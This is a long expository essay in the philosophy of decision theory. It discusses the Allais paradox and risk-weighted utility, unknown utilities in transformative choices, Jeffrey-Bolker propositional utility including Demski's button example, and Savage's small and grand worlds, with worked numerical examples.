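Much of the appeal of risk-weighted utility comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (A) to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing (B). Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (C) to an 11% chance of $1 million (D). No utilities fit both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.1 × u($5 million), while preferring C to D means that it is smaller.

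The risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p² does fit both if the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. But this treats the money as a final outcome, although a person who takes the million may still fall ill or lose it in a lawsuit. Since the rule applies only to fully specified outcomes, Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's original utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

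| Option | Possible prizes | REU, money as final outcome | REU, rest of life uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 1% nothing, 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C | 90% nothing, 10% $5 million | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D | 89% nothing, 11% $1 million | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

The preference for A over B disappears because A was attractive for carrying no risk, and in the grand world it carries a lot of risk. Making the agent more risk-averse does not restore the pattern. Thoma and Weisberg replaced the square with other powers and found that D overtakes C before A overtakes B.

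With a standard deviation of 0.1, a power slightly above 2 recovers the pattern, but the agent must be extraordinarily confident that $1 million would improve their life. The centre of the curve for $1 million is then ten standard deviations above the life the agent expects without it, so the chance of ending up below that level is less than one in 10²³. Even with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance is only about one in three million, which Thoma and Weisberg thought implausibly small.

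Uncertainty about the rest of an agent's wealth can change whether it should accept a small bet. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) considers an even bet to win $11 or lose $10. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars, the bet alone scores −10 + 0.25 × 21 = −4.75, so the agent refuses it. Now suppose the agent's wealth is already uncertain, independently of the bet, and follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal one) with a standard deviation of at least $200. Then, for any given sum, accepting the bet doesn't lower the chance of ending up with at least that much. The agent must therefore accept the bet under every rule that depends only on the probabilities of final wealth and favours more money over less.

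That includes expected utility, but the invariance result still holds. If each sum of money has the average utility of the futures it might belong to, taking the bet also has the higher expected utility in the coarse table. People still often refuse such bets. In a survey of clients of a US bank, with median wealth above $10 million, 71% turned down a hypothetical bet with equal chances of winning $550 or losing $500. Mu and colleagues, who cite the survey, conclude that the usual theories can't explain such refusals unless people judge the bet separately from the other risks they face.

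### Buchak's replies and the redescription of risk

Buchak first questions the details of Thoma and Weisberg's model. For most people, $5 million is probably less than twice as good as $1 million, and a ratio of 1.3 makes the Allais pattern easier to recover. She also replaces the model's bell curves with lopsided ones. A million dollars protects people against the worst outcomes, so she gives its curve a high peak and a long tail of less good lives. With these changes and r(p) = p², she recovers the pattern at what she describes as a spread of 0.17.

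The figure of 0.17 is misleading because skewing a bell curve also narrows it. At the skew she uses, the standard deviation is only about 0.106, close to the 0.1 she had agreed was too small. Her model does make bad luck less improbable. The chance that life with the million turns out no better than the average life without it is about one in three million, roughly as in Thoma and Weisberg's model with 0.2. But she also says that a million opens up a larger range of possible lives, and it is unclear why the long tail should lie only on the bad side.

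Her other reply is that the set-up of a thought experiment determines its grand world. Someone who answers a trolley problem by offering to jump onto the tracks has not accepted the set-up, and neither has someone who worries about lawsuits in Allais's problem, where the money stands for something valuable in itself. She notes that the Allais pattern also appears with health outcomes, where 14 of 38 people in one study showed it. She argues that if people really face the simple choice, their reasoning is correct and her rule captures it, but that they are misapplying this reasoning if they face the complicated one.

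This is a reasonable defence of the rule as an account of imagined choices, but it concedes a lot. Thoma and Weisberg point out that, on Buchak's own account and given plausible assumptions, people who follow her rule would make nearly the same choices in the grand world as people who maximise expected utility. *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for agents guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action over time. An agent who has to simplify would then do better to use ordinary expected utility, even if the risk-weighted rule were the correct ideal. Expected utility gives the same answers in the small world as in the grand world, and its grand-world answers nearly match those of the risk-weighted rule.

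The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the small world by arguing that evaluation has to stop somewhere, and that an agent may treat anything beyond that point as irrelevant. Thoma and Weisberg reply that the same details will matter to the agent in other decisions. Someone who ignores interest rates when choosing between Allais's gambles will care about them when deciding where to put the million, so what is ultimately valuable would change from one decision to the next.

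A defender of expected utility might instead account for the Allais choices by adding detail to the outcomes. A complete world includes the options the agent turned down, and "nothing, after refusing a certain million" may be worse than plain "nothing". Richard Pettigrew generalised this strategy by assigning an adjusted utility to each pair of outcome and act, so that the average of the adjusted utilities equals the risk-weighted score.

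Buchak objects that the adjusted numbers don't describe anything the agent values. In one of her examples, outcomes worth 3, 5 and 6 have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and their adjusted utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome has the lowest number. Subtracting 3 from the original utilities only changes their scale, but the adjusted utilities become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which puts the best outcome above the worst. Her objection to this construction seems right, though it doesn't show that people never care about what they turned down.

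### Utilities that nobody knows yet

The averaging formula uses the utilities of detailed worlds, but the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always know these utilities. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) discusses her example of someone deciding whether to become a parent. Some people can learn what being a parent is like only by becoming one. If the value of being a parent depends partly on what it is like, they cannot know its utility when they decide, so they cannot calculate an expected utility.

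Pettigrew notes that the objection applies only to some uses of the theory. Constructivists, who derive utilities from preferences, can say that people know their utilities by knowing what they prefer. A theorist who uses expected utility only to judge choices can say that an act may maximise expected utility without the agent knowing it. The objection does apply to realists who want people to deliberate with the numbers.

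For them, he suggests treating the unknown utility like any other unknown fact. Suppose being a parent might have a utility of −12, 3 or 10. The agent divides "becomes a parent" into three possibilities, one for each utility, and gives each a probability, perhaps after finding that 30%, 60% and 10% of existing parents fall into these groups. The expected utility of becoming a parent is then 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. If an application to adopt is certain to succeed and not applying has a utility of 0, the agent should not apply.

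Paul's solution is to count only the value of discovering, or not discovering, what the experience is like. Pettigrew replies that this ignores most of what makes parenthood good or bad, and is no better than counting only its moral or aesthetic value. Paul thinks Pettigrew's method alienates people from their own choices, because they decide by looking up how strangers feel instead of imagining their own future. Pettigrew answers that they consult the statistics as evidence about their own utilities. That seems to answer Paul's objection, provided the evidence is good enough.

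Sarah Moss doubts that it is. She holds that a probability can be a reason for acting only if it amounts to knowledge, and figures for all parents don't rule out quite different figures for adoptive parents, or for people with less family support. If the shares among adoptive parents were 20%, 60% and 20%, for example, the average would be 1.4 instead of −0.8, and the agent should apply.

Splitting the outcome therefore answers Paul's original objection, since the agent can average over utilities without knowing which is correct. But the agent now needs exact probabilities for those utilities, and these may be just as hard to justify.

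### Ignoring a detail and never thinking of it

Even Pettigrew's method assumes that the prospective parent has thought of all the possibilities. Smith says that drilling into his wall might also release plaster, wood or concrete. He could list these, but because he is indifferent to them, he needs no opinion on how likely each one is.

The table omits details the agent has never considered as well as those the agent doesn't care about, so unawareness can look like indifference. The difference shows when someone mentions the detail. A commuter who doesn't care about the colour of the seats has no reason to change anything on hearing that they are blue, but one who had never thought of the office being closed may decide to phone before leaving after hearing that it might be.

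A defender could say that the utility of "on time" already reflects details the commuter has never listed. This is plausible for a journey the commuter has made hundreds of times, because a general impression of those mornings will reflect crowded platforms and broken lifts roughly in proportion to how often they occur. It is much less plausible for the conservationist, who has no earlier moth releases to learn from and may value "the moth eats the cactus" without allowing for the worlds in which the moth becomes a pest.

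## The case for valuing propositions instead of complete worlds

One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the value of the swim depends on what it may lead to, and so partly on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp or drown. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might have a value that does not depend on probabilities. But nobody has ever considered every detail of a complete world, and Richard Jeffrey's theory does not need complete worlds.

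Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In it, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, such as "the commuter takes the car", "the trains run" and "the commuter is late". Each proposition has both a probability and a utility, which Jeffrey called its desirability. A proposition's desirability is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true.

### The desirability of "A or B"

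If A and B cannot both be true, Jeffrey's rule is

U(A or B) = [p(A) × U(A) + p(B) × U(B)] / [p(A) + p(B)].

Suppose the swimmer assigns probability 0.57 to swimming without cramp, which has utility 10, and 0.03 to swimming with cramp. Swimming with cramp divides into drowning, with probability 0.0003 and utility −1,000, and surviving, with probability 0.0297 and utility 0. The utility of swimming with cramp is then (0.0003 × (−1,000) + 0.0297 × 0)/0.03 = −10, and the utility of swimming is (0.57 × 10 + 0.03 × (−10))/0.6 = 9.

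This is the same kind of weighted average that gave groups of worlds their utilities, but here there is no lowest level. The swimmer could divide "drowns" further, by whether the friends are watching, and −1,000 would then be an average too. The rule requires the numbers to be consistent with one another, but the agent can settle any of them first. Someone who has swum there every summer may be surer of the 9 than of the more specific utilities it averages.

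The 0.6 in the calculation is the swimmer's probability of going for the swim. Jeffrey, unlike Savage, assigns probabilities to acts, which affects the earlier example of the two trains. Arriving on time had a utility of 10.6 by the 7.40 and 9.4 by the 8.05. In Jeffrey's theory "on time by train" has a single utility, which is 10 if the commuter thinks the two trains equally likely and 10.48 if the probability of taking the 7.40 is 0.9. The commuter can choose without knowing this utility, because the choice is between "takes the 7.40" and "takes the 8.05", and each has its own utility however finely the commuter divides it. Bradley thinks any adequate theory should tolerate different framings in this way.

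Jeffrey thought his theory's main advantage was that it avoids the impossible acts that Savage's agent must rank. Broome explains that to rank such acts, an agent must imagine causal relations different from the ones it believes in. Jeffrey's agent joins propositions only with "or", which leaves the probability of each unchanged. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a recent defence of the approach, uses "austerity" to mean that the agent never has to rank something it considers impossible.

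Treating one's own acts as news leads to a well-known problem. Broome describes a game between twins who think alike. If both act nicely, each gets 5. If both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one acts nastily, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. If you are 90% sure that your twin will do whatever you do, "I act nicely" has a utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet you get more by acting nastily whatever your twin does, and your choice has no effect on hers. Broome concludes that the theory may be wrong about what to choose but is right about what would be good news. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates the framework from the rule for choosing, and notes that causal rules can use the same propositions. The objection is therefore no reason to return to complete worlds.

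### Bolker's axioms

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and presented it to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). His agent ranks propositions that form a Boolean algebra, which contains "not A" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B. For every set of mutually exclusive propositions in the algebra, even an infinite set, the algebra must also contain a proposition that is true if any one of them is. Mathematicians call such an algebra complete, in a sense unrelated to the completeness of preferences.

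Bolker's algebra is also atomless, meaning that the agent can divide any proposition except a contradiction into two more specific ones. If someone tosses a coin forever, the agent can divide "the first ten tosses are heads" according to the eleventh toss, divide each of the resulting propositions according to the twelfth, and so on. No proposition in the algebra picks out a single world, because the agent couldn't divide such a proposition.

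In words, the axioms are as follows.

- Ordering: The ranking is complete and transitive.
- Averaging: If A and B exclude each other and the agent prefers A to B, "A or B" ranks between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it ranks level with both.
- Impartiality: A certain test for whether two propositions are equally probable gives the same answer however the agent carries it out.
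- Continuity: Roughly, if a series of ever narrower or ever wider propositions closes in on some proposition, their places in the ranking close in on its place.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* illustrates averaging with someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. That person should rank "one or the other" between the two. Broome points out that averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which covers mixtures with any probabilities the theorist chooses.

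Averaging also excludes propositions with a probability of zero, because adding one to a better proposition would leave the average unchanged, when the axiom requires it to fall. Bolker defended this by saying that a person can leave these propositions out. One reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objected that a constant of nature might have any of a continuous range of values, each with a probability of zero, although one of them must be correct. Endless coin tosses raise the same problem, since every complete sequence of results has a probability of zero and one of them will happen.

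The impartiality axiom uses a test of whether two equally valued propositions are equally probable. Let A and B exclude each other and each have a utility of 5, and let C, which excludes both, have a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.1. If A and B each have a probability of 0.1, "A or C" and "B or C" both have a utility of 7.5. If A's probability is 0.3 instead, the utility of "A or C" falls to (0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10)/0.4 = 6.25, because A has more weight in the average. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two combinations only if A and B are equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every C whose utility differs from that of A and B.

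Broome finds it unsatisfactory that the explanation of the impartiality axiom already relies on expected utility, though he says the same of Savage's P4. According to Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, averaging and continuity are enough to attach a number to each proposition, but only impartiality guarantees that the numbers come from a probability function and a utility function. In his notes for a 1998 symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". If he is right, Jeffrey's theory avoids Savage's impossible gambles less completely than it appears to.

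### One ranking, several probability functions

Even with all these axioms, the ranking usually fits more than one probability function. Choose the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has a utility of 0. Bolker's uniqueness theorem implies that if p and U fit the agent's preferences, so do

p\*(A) = p(A) × (1 + c × U(A)) and U\*(A) = a × U(A)/(1 + c × U(A)),

where a is any positive number and c is any number that keeps 1 + c × U(A) above zero for every proposition. Nothing else fits, apart from changes of the zero point.

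Suppose a commuter is sure to take the train. The utilities are 3 if the trains run and there is a seat, −1 if they run and there is no seat, and −9 if they fail. With a = 19/18 and c = 1/18, the two sets of numbers are as follows.

| Proposition | p | U | p\* | U\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains run, seat | 0.45 | 3 | 0.525 | 2.71 |
| Trains run | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Trains run with a seat, or trains fail | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.575 | 0.83 |
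| Trains run, no seat | 0.45 | −1 | 0.425 | −1.12 |
| Trains run without a seat, or trains fail | 0.55 | −2.45 | 0.475 | −3 |
| Trains fail | 0.10 | −9 | 0.05 | −19 |

Both sets of numbers give the same order from best to worst and satisfy Jeffrey's rule. In the second set, train failures are half as probable but about twice as bad. The preferences do not even determine whether the commuter thinks a seat more likely than no seat, since p makes them equally probable and p\* does not. In Savage's theory, questions about bets on the trains and on coins would determine this. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey attributed the indeterminacy in their own theory to the lack of such questions.

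The second set of numbers works only if every proposition has a utility above −18, because 1 + U/18 is zero or negative when U is −18 or less. If the commuter can think of something with a utility of −20, c must be less than 1/20. If utility has no lower bound, no positive c is small enough, and if it has no upper bound, no negative c works. The probabilities are therefore unique when utility is unbounded in both directions.

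Savage's theory could not use this solution, because with unbounded utilities a theorist could construct a gamble with infinite expected utility, such as one worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Jeffrey's theory does not let the theorist choose the probabilities, so unbounded utilities need not cause this trouble. But it is hard to say what it means for an agent's utilities to be unbounded. Broome notes that the agent's ranking must have no best or worst proposition, that this is not enough because some bounded rankings also have neither, and that Jeffrey's exact condition is "intuitively opaque". To have exact probabilities in this way, an agent must also give some possibility a utility below any given number, which is a considerable idealisation.

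In the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a defender of the theory mentions that the probabilities can also be made unique by counting the agent's comparisons of probability as evidence alongside preferences. A single comparison can be enough. If the commuter judges a seat and no seat equally probable, c must be 0, because any other c would raise one probability relative to the other. A realist about degrees of belief can easily accept this, but it conflicts with the constructivist's aim of defining probability by preferences alone.

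### Demski's button

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski used Jeffrey's theory to argue against what he called reductive utility. This is the view that possible worlds are, more or less, complete physical configurations of the universe, that a rational agent's utility function assigns a number to each world, and that a computer with a full description of a world could calculate this number to any desired accuracy.

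Demski complains that valuing complete worlds would require an agent who cares about beauty to have a utility function that could detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. If utility attaches to propositions, the agent can value "the garden is beautiful" directly, even if it has never heard of quarks. Demski also argues that an algebra without maximally specific propositions is a reasonable model, because agents can always add another fact to a world they imagine.

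His main example is an agent that has to press a button but can choose the day. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. An endless row of digits represents a complete history, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program can search the row and return 10 when it finds a 1. But if the row is all zeros, the program runs for ever, because no finite number of zeros excludes a later 1. This simple utility function is therefore not computable, even approximately.

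To calculate its expected utility, an agent that values propositions needs only a probability that it will press the button at some time. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 that it never will, 0.4 that it will on the first day, 0.2 on the second, 0.1 on the third, and so on, halving each day. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. After one day without a press, the probability of an eventual press is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the expected utility falls to about 3.3. After two, three and four days without a press, it is 0, −3.3 and −6. The agent can update these figures easily, although it can't establish in any finite number of days that it will never press the button. "I press it today" has a utility of 10 throughout, so, as Demski notes, such an agent would press at once.

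### The replies

One reader replied that an agent can have a function over outcomes without imagining each of them, just as a person can understand the function x² without imagining every number. The reader added that people judge an action by asking how likely its outcome is to have the features they care about, which is a rough version of taking an expectation over outcomes. The button example supports this reply, because the single sentence "Ten if there is a 1 anywhere in the row, and minus ten if there is not" gives a utility to every complete history. An agent cannot work out the answer by reading the row digit by digit, and no agent ever has a complete row to read.

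A defender of complete worlds can therefore keep the utility function and drop the claim that it must be computable, a claim Savage never made. In the discussion, Demski accepted that he had offered only a possibly more useful alternative to one particular view. He still held that an agent uses only the values of propositions, so those values should be computable, whether or not they come from a computable function on worlds.

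Another reader thought the example used a badly chosen set of worlds. With only two outcomes, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed", the utility function is trivial. Demski answered that the agent can observe only single days, and that each day might also bring rewards of its own. But the reader pointed out that Savage separates outcomes from states, so the agent can have beliefs about days without including them in the outcomes. The difficulty is then in finding the probability of an eventual press, which Jeffrey's agent needs as well.

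A reviewer of the post gave an example in which this probability is uncomputable. Suppose a computer program is picked at random at the beginning of time, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. Anyone can calculate the probability of a press on day n by running the possible programs for n steps. But the probability of a press at some time is the probability that a random program ever stops. No program can calculate this to arbitrary accuracy, because there is no general way to tell which of the programs still running will stop later. The utility of the agent's situation is then uncomputable in Jeffrey's theory too.

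Demski replied to such worries that Jeffrey's agent need not make the probability of an eventual press equal the sum of the probabilities for each day. No agent can check an infinite sum, so it could settle on some computable number instead. Bolker's continuity axiom seems to rule this out. As n grows, the proposition "I never press the button, or I first press it after day n" approaches "I never press the button", so its utility must approach −10. This requires the probability of a first press after day n to shrink to zero, which means the daily probabilities must add up to the probability of an eventual press. If an agent's probabilities didn't add up this way, Bolker's theorem could no longer be used to derive them from its preferences.

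### From endless detail to endless propositions

Jeffrey's theory removes some of what makes Savage's agent unrealistic. It doesn't need omelettes made from rotten eggs, or any proposition as detailed as a complete history. But the agent in Bolker's theorem must rank every pair of propositions in an infinite algebra. The algebra is uncountable because it includes every infinite combination of mutually exclusive propositions. Gaifman and Liu dropped a similar requirement from Savage's theory. The agent must also still be logically omniscient, because a Boolean algebra treats logically equivalent propositions as one.

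Someone who can always divide a proposition further need not already have a utility for every part. Demski's point that people can always add another fact is therefore plausible but supports less than Bolker assumes. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) illustrates the difference by using Jeffrey's theory to model an agent that refines its view of a decision problem. The agent's complete representation is an atomless algebra of "all conceivable propositions", with every probability and utility specified. While working on a problem, the agent has a much smaller representation, and the infinitely detailed one is the standard it is approaching.

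Worlds do not disappear entirely. Although no single proposition describes a world, a theorist can define one as a consistent set of propositions that settles every question in the algebra. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (2024) does something similar for agents who judge a description cautiously instead of by its average. It starts with a ranking of coarse descriptions, constructs a space of outcomes that would explain the ranking, and proves that under certain conditions there is a unique smallest such space. The agent need not have thought of these outcomes, which is an advantage over Savage's theory, but the theorist still has infinitely many of them whenever the algebra is infinite.

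Most of this comes from Bolker's theorem, not Jeffrey's rule. A reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggested skipping the theorem and adopting the rule directly, together with the usual axioms of probability. The rule then works for the commuter's three basic possibilities in the table above. These combine into seven propositions that are not contradictions, and the probabilities and utilities of the three basic possibilities determine those of all seven. An agent can use Jeffrey's rule on this scale without infinite detail or infinitely many propositions, but its preferences don't show that the six numbers are exact. In so small an algebra, "the trains run and there is a seat" also serves as a complete world, because it is the most detailed proposition the commuter considers. Its utility of 3 still has to allow for everything that might follow from the journey.

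## The case for using expected utility only in small worlds

Taken to its limit, Savage's theory leaves a person only one decision, which is how to live. The person would consider what every possible plan for the rest of their life would lead to in every state of the world, then choose one plan for good. Savage wrote that this "extreme idealization" had guided his whole argument. In a footnote he explained that he meant someone mature enough to choose a policy for the rest of their life, not a newborn baby. He found the idea stimulating but highly unrealistic, and mentioned one attempt to apply utility to decisions of this kind, by the economist Milton Friedman.

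*The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by Savage's son Sam, quotes the two proverbs his father used to contrast the opposing views. "Look before you leap" stands for planning ahead for everything, as the theory requires, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for the opposite approach. Savage thought people could not plan even a picnic by following the first proverb. Binmore reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world.

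Binmore takes this to mean that Savage thought the theory valid only in small worlds. Other passages suggest that Savage thought it valid in the grand world too, but impossible to apply there. He wrote that choosing the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. His main objection to using the entire history of the universe was that it is too vague, and he added that a smaller world is often a useful simplification. If Binmore is right, someone facing a large world needs a different theory. On the other reading, they need a simplified problem with nearly the same answer as the full one.

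The idea of a grand world is seriously vague. 園 (1993), in *サヴェジ基礎論における術語worldについて(1)*, a Japanese commentary on Savage's use of the word "world", points out that Savage never formally defined it. The commentary's example is how long a person will live. This depends partly on what the person does, so it is an outcome and not a state. The state would have to be a fixed, unknown condition that determines how long the person would live for each way they might live.

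### A small world inside the grand one

Savage introduced his construction with a man called Jones, who can spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three definite outcomes, but the convertible is more fragile, and Jones will be glad of it only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm and scenic. He will want the money if illness in the family is about to cause a financial emergency, and he will prefer either car if heavy inflation is coming. Savage concluded that what people treat as a sure outcome is usually a gamble, and that perhaps nobody can ever describe a true outcome even approximately.

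Savage built small worlds out of gambles. A small-world state is a set of grand-world states that the agent treats as one. A small-world outcome, such as owning a convertible, is a grand-world act, because it leads to different final outcomes in different grand-world states. A small-world act assigns one of these outcomes to each small-world state.

Suppose Jones has a lottery ticket that wins the convertible if the number drawn is even and nothing if it is odd. Let s be a grand-world state, let [s] be the small-world state that contains it, and let f be the act of taking the ticket. If the number drawn in s is even, f([s]) is the convertible, and the final outcome, f([s])(s), is whatever owning the convertible leads to in s. Savage noted that a prize is often an opportunity to choose, since $1,000 can buy many things, but he let the best available choice stand for the prize.

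By definition, Jones prefers one ticket to another if he prefers the grand-world act that the first ticket amounts to. The small world then satisfies some of Savage's axioms automatically. Its ranking inherits completeness, transitivity and P2 from the grand-world ranking, and P7 holds if there are finitely many prizes. The other four axioms can fail, but Savage thought that people could usually satisfy them by enlarging the small world a little, for example by adding coin tosses.

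Savage called a small world that satisfies all seven axioms a pseudo-microcosm. It is a true microcosm only if its probabilities and utilities also match those of the grand world. He was somewhat surprised to find that the utilities always match, but the probabilities may not.

### An umbrella as the prize

Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.5, and an umbrella is worth 20 to the agent if it rains and 10 if it does not. One bet gives the agent an umbrella if it rains and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10. The opposite bet gives an umbrella only if it stays dry and is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

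Now suppose the small world has just two prizes, an umbrella and nothing, and its states describe only the weather and the tosses of a fair coin. An umbrella for certain is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, so a bet that pays an umbrella if a coin event with probability x occurs is worth 15x. The agent finds this coin bet as good as the bet on rain when x is 10/15, and as good as the bet on dry weather when x is 5/15. The agent's choices therefore suggest a probability of 2/3 for rain and 1/3 for dry weather. These probabilities add to 1, and the choices satisfy all the axioms.

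Savage's general formula for the probability q that such choices suggest for an event B is

q(B) = p(B) × (average gap in value between the prizes if B occurs) / (average gap overall),

where p(B) is the grand-world probability. For rain, this gives 0.5 × 20/15 = 2/3.

This is the same problem as with the free taxi ride, but here the axioms do not exclude it. P4 requires that the agent's preferences between bets not depend on the prize, so it would reveal the error if the small world also included a prize worth the same in all weather. If a cash prize is worth 10 either way, both bets are worth 5. The agent would prefer the bet on rain when the prize is an umbrella but be indifferent when it is cash, which violates P4. With only one prize worth having, the agent cannot violate P4 in this way. Savage's mathematical example shows that adding prizes does not help if their values are all multiples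 of one another. A prize of two umbrellas, together worth 40 in the rain and 20 otherwise, would again suggest that the probability of rain is 2/3.

The false probability does no harm inside the small world. The umbrella's utility there is its average of 15, so the two bets are worth 2/3 × 15 = 10 and 1/3 × 15 = 5, which are the correct values. Savage's result about utilities implies that the same is true of every pseudo-microcosm. The error matters when the agent uses the probability for another decision. Suppose a bet gains 10 if it rains and loses 15 if it does not, whatever an umbrella is worth. With a probability of 2/3, its expected utility is about 1.67 and the agent would accept it, but with the correct probability, its expected utility is −2.5.

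Calling 2/3 false assumes a correct figure to compare it with. A realist can say that 2/3 differs from the agent's actual degree of confidence in rain. A constructivist can only say that the agent's preferences over the whole grand world would give 0.5, and no real agent has all those preferences.

### Savage's caution and Shafer's analogy

A pseudo-microcosm gives the right probabilities if the average gap in value between two of its prizes is the same whichever small-world event occurs. The umbrella fails this condition because the gap is 20 in the rain and 10 in dry weather. Two prizes with fixed final values would meet it automatically, and Gaifman and Liu's version of the theorem assumes two such prizes. But Savage admitted that the idea of a fixed final value itself takes the grand world seriously, a point he owed to a conversation with Francesco Brambilla. He saw no way to verify the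 condition in general without taking the grand world "much too seriously".

Savage still thought that people could be confident of it in some cases, such as a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum. The number drawn usually affects a person's life only through the prize, though there are exceptions, such as when a relative also has a ticket. He considered the danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm remote, but regarded the lack of a usable test as "ground for caution". 園 (2000) stresses this caution in *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)*, a later part of the Japanese commentary, because a person can follow the small-world axioms faithfully and still have a distorted probability.

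Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, requires less of a small world. He holds that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison may not be convincing, and sometimes another kind of argument is better.

His view explains why an umbrella is a poor prize for a bet on rain. The umbrella is worth more if it rains, whereas a casino chip is worth the same whichever number wins. Anyone can see this without surveying the grand world. Shafer doubts the analogy for what is in effect the reason in Savage's condition, but he needs only good grounds for thinking that the prize resembles a chip, not a proof.

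A drawback of this view is that expected utility loses much of its authority. Savage wanted people to use his axioms to correct their decisions, but a person may reasonably reject an analogy. Shafer accepts that the theory's claim to authority needs revising, and argues that Savage's case for it relied heavily on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted.

### Joyce's answer to the problem

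Joyce wants a theory that people can apply directly to small worlds, and in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2009) credits Jeffrey's theory with solving the problem neatly. In Jeffrey's theory, "an umbrella in the rain" and "an umbrella in dry weather" are separate propositions, with utilities of 20 and 10. The bet on rain is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, as before. An agent who uses the coarser description "wins an umbrella" must give it a utility of 20 for the bet on rain and 10 for the opposite bet. The probability of rain stays at 0.5 throughout.

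This shows how to use a small world when the probabilities are already known, but not how to find them from choices. The values of 10 and 5 would also fit an agent who gives rain a probability of 2/3 and values an umbrella at 15 in any weather. According to *Savage, Leonard James*, an encyclopedia entry, Joyce's theorem replaces constant acts with axioms about coherent extensions of preferences. The idea is that an agent with only some preferences could add the rest without contradiction. The agent's preferences about umbrellas have at least two such extensions, one with a probability of 0.5 and one with 2/3. To decide between them, the theorist needs further preferences or the agent's opinion about the weather.

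Joyce also criticised David Lewis's causal decision theory for failing to apply to the small-world decisions that people actually face. Lewis's states are complete accounts of how everything the agent cares about depends on what the agent does, which is far more than a commuter considers. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) proposes a variant of Lewis's theory meant to apply to small worlds and to use causal models.

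Peter Fishburn's 1973 theory provides another way to find the correct probability. Gyntelberg and Hansen (2009), in *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"*, explain that the agent in this theory also ranks conditional options, such as "an umbrella, given that it rains". The utility of an umbrella is then the average of its utilities in rain and in dry weather, weighted by the probability of each kind of weather. If those utilities are 20 and 10 and the overall utility is 15, then 15 = 20p + 10(1 − p), so the probability of rain, p, is 0.5. The method requires the agent to compare an umbrella given rain with an umbrella given dry weather, even though nobody can choose the weather.

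Gyntelberg and Hansen's own theory fits many small worlds into one grand world, but it loses this advantage because it adds an axiom that makes the agent indifferent between a bet and a lottery with the same prizes and probabilities. The umbrella example violates this axiom, since a lottery with a 0.5 chance of an umbrella is worth 7.5, while the bet on rain is worth 10.

### What Binmore means by a large world

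For Savage, a small world is any simplified version of the grand one, but Binmore uses the term differently. In his *Making decisions in large worlds*, a world is small if an agent can always consider every possibility before acting, and large otherwise. The umbrella world is small in both senses, since an agent can easily consider rain and dry weather in advance, but it still gives the wrong probability. Binmore's restriction therefore doesn't guarantee a good small world. It guards against a different failure, in which something happens that the agent never considered.

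He thinks that Savage's agents start with gut feelings, which usually conflict, rather than with probabilities that they then revise. Suppose a commuter feels that the trains have a 0.9 probability of running, but that this probability would be 0.6 after a forecast of snow and 0.95 after any other forecast. The commuter also feels that a forecast of snow has a probability of 0.2. These feelings are inconsistent, because 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.88, not 0.9. The commuter could make them consistent by raising 0.6 to 0.7 or by lowering 0.9 to 0.88, depending on which feeling seems more trustworthy.

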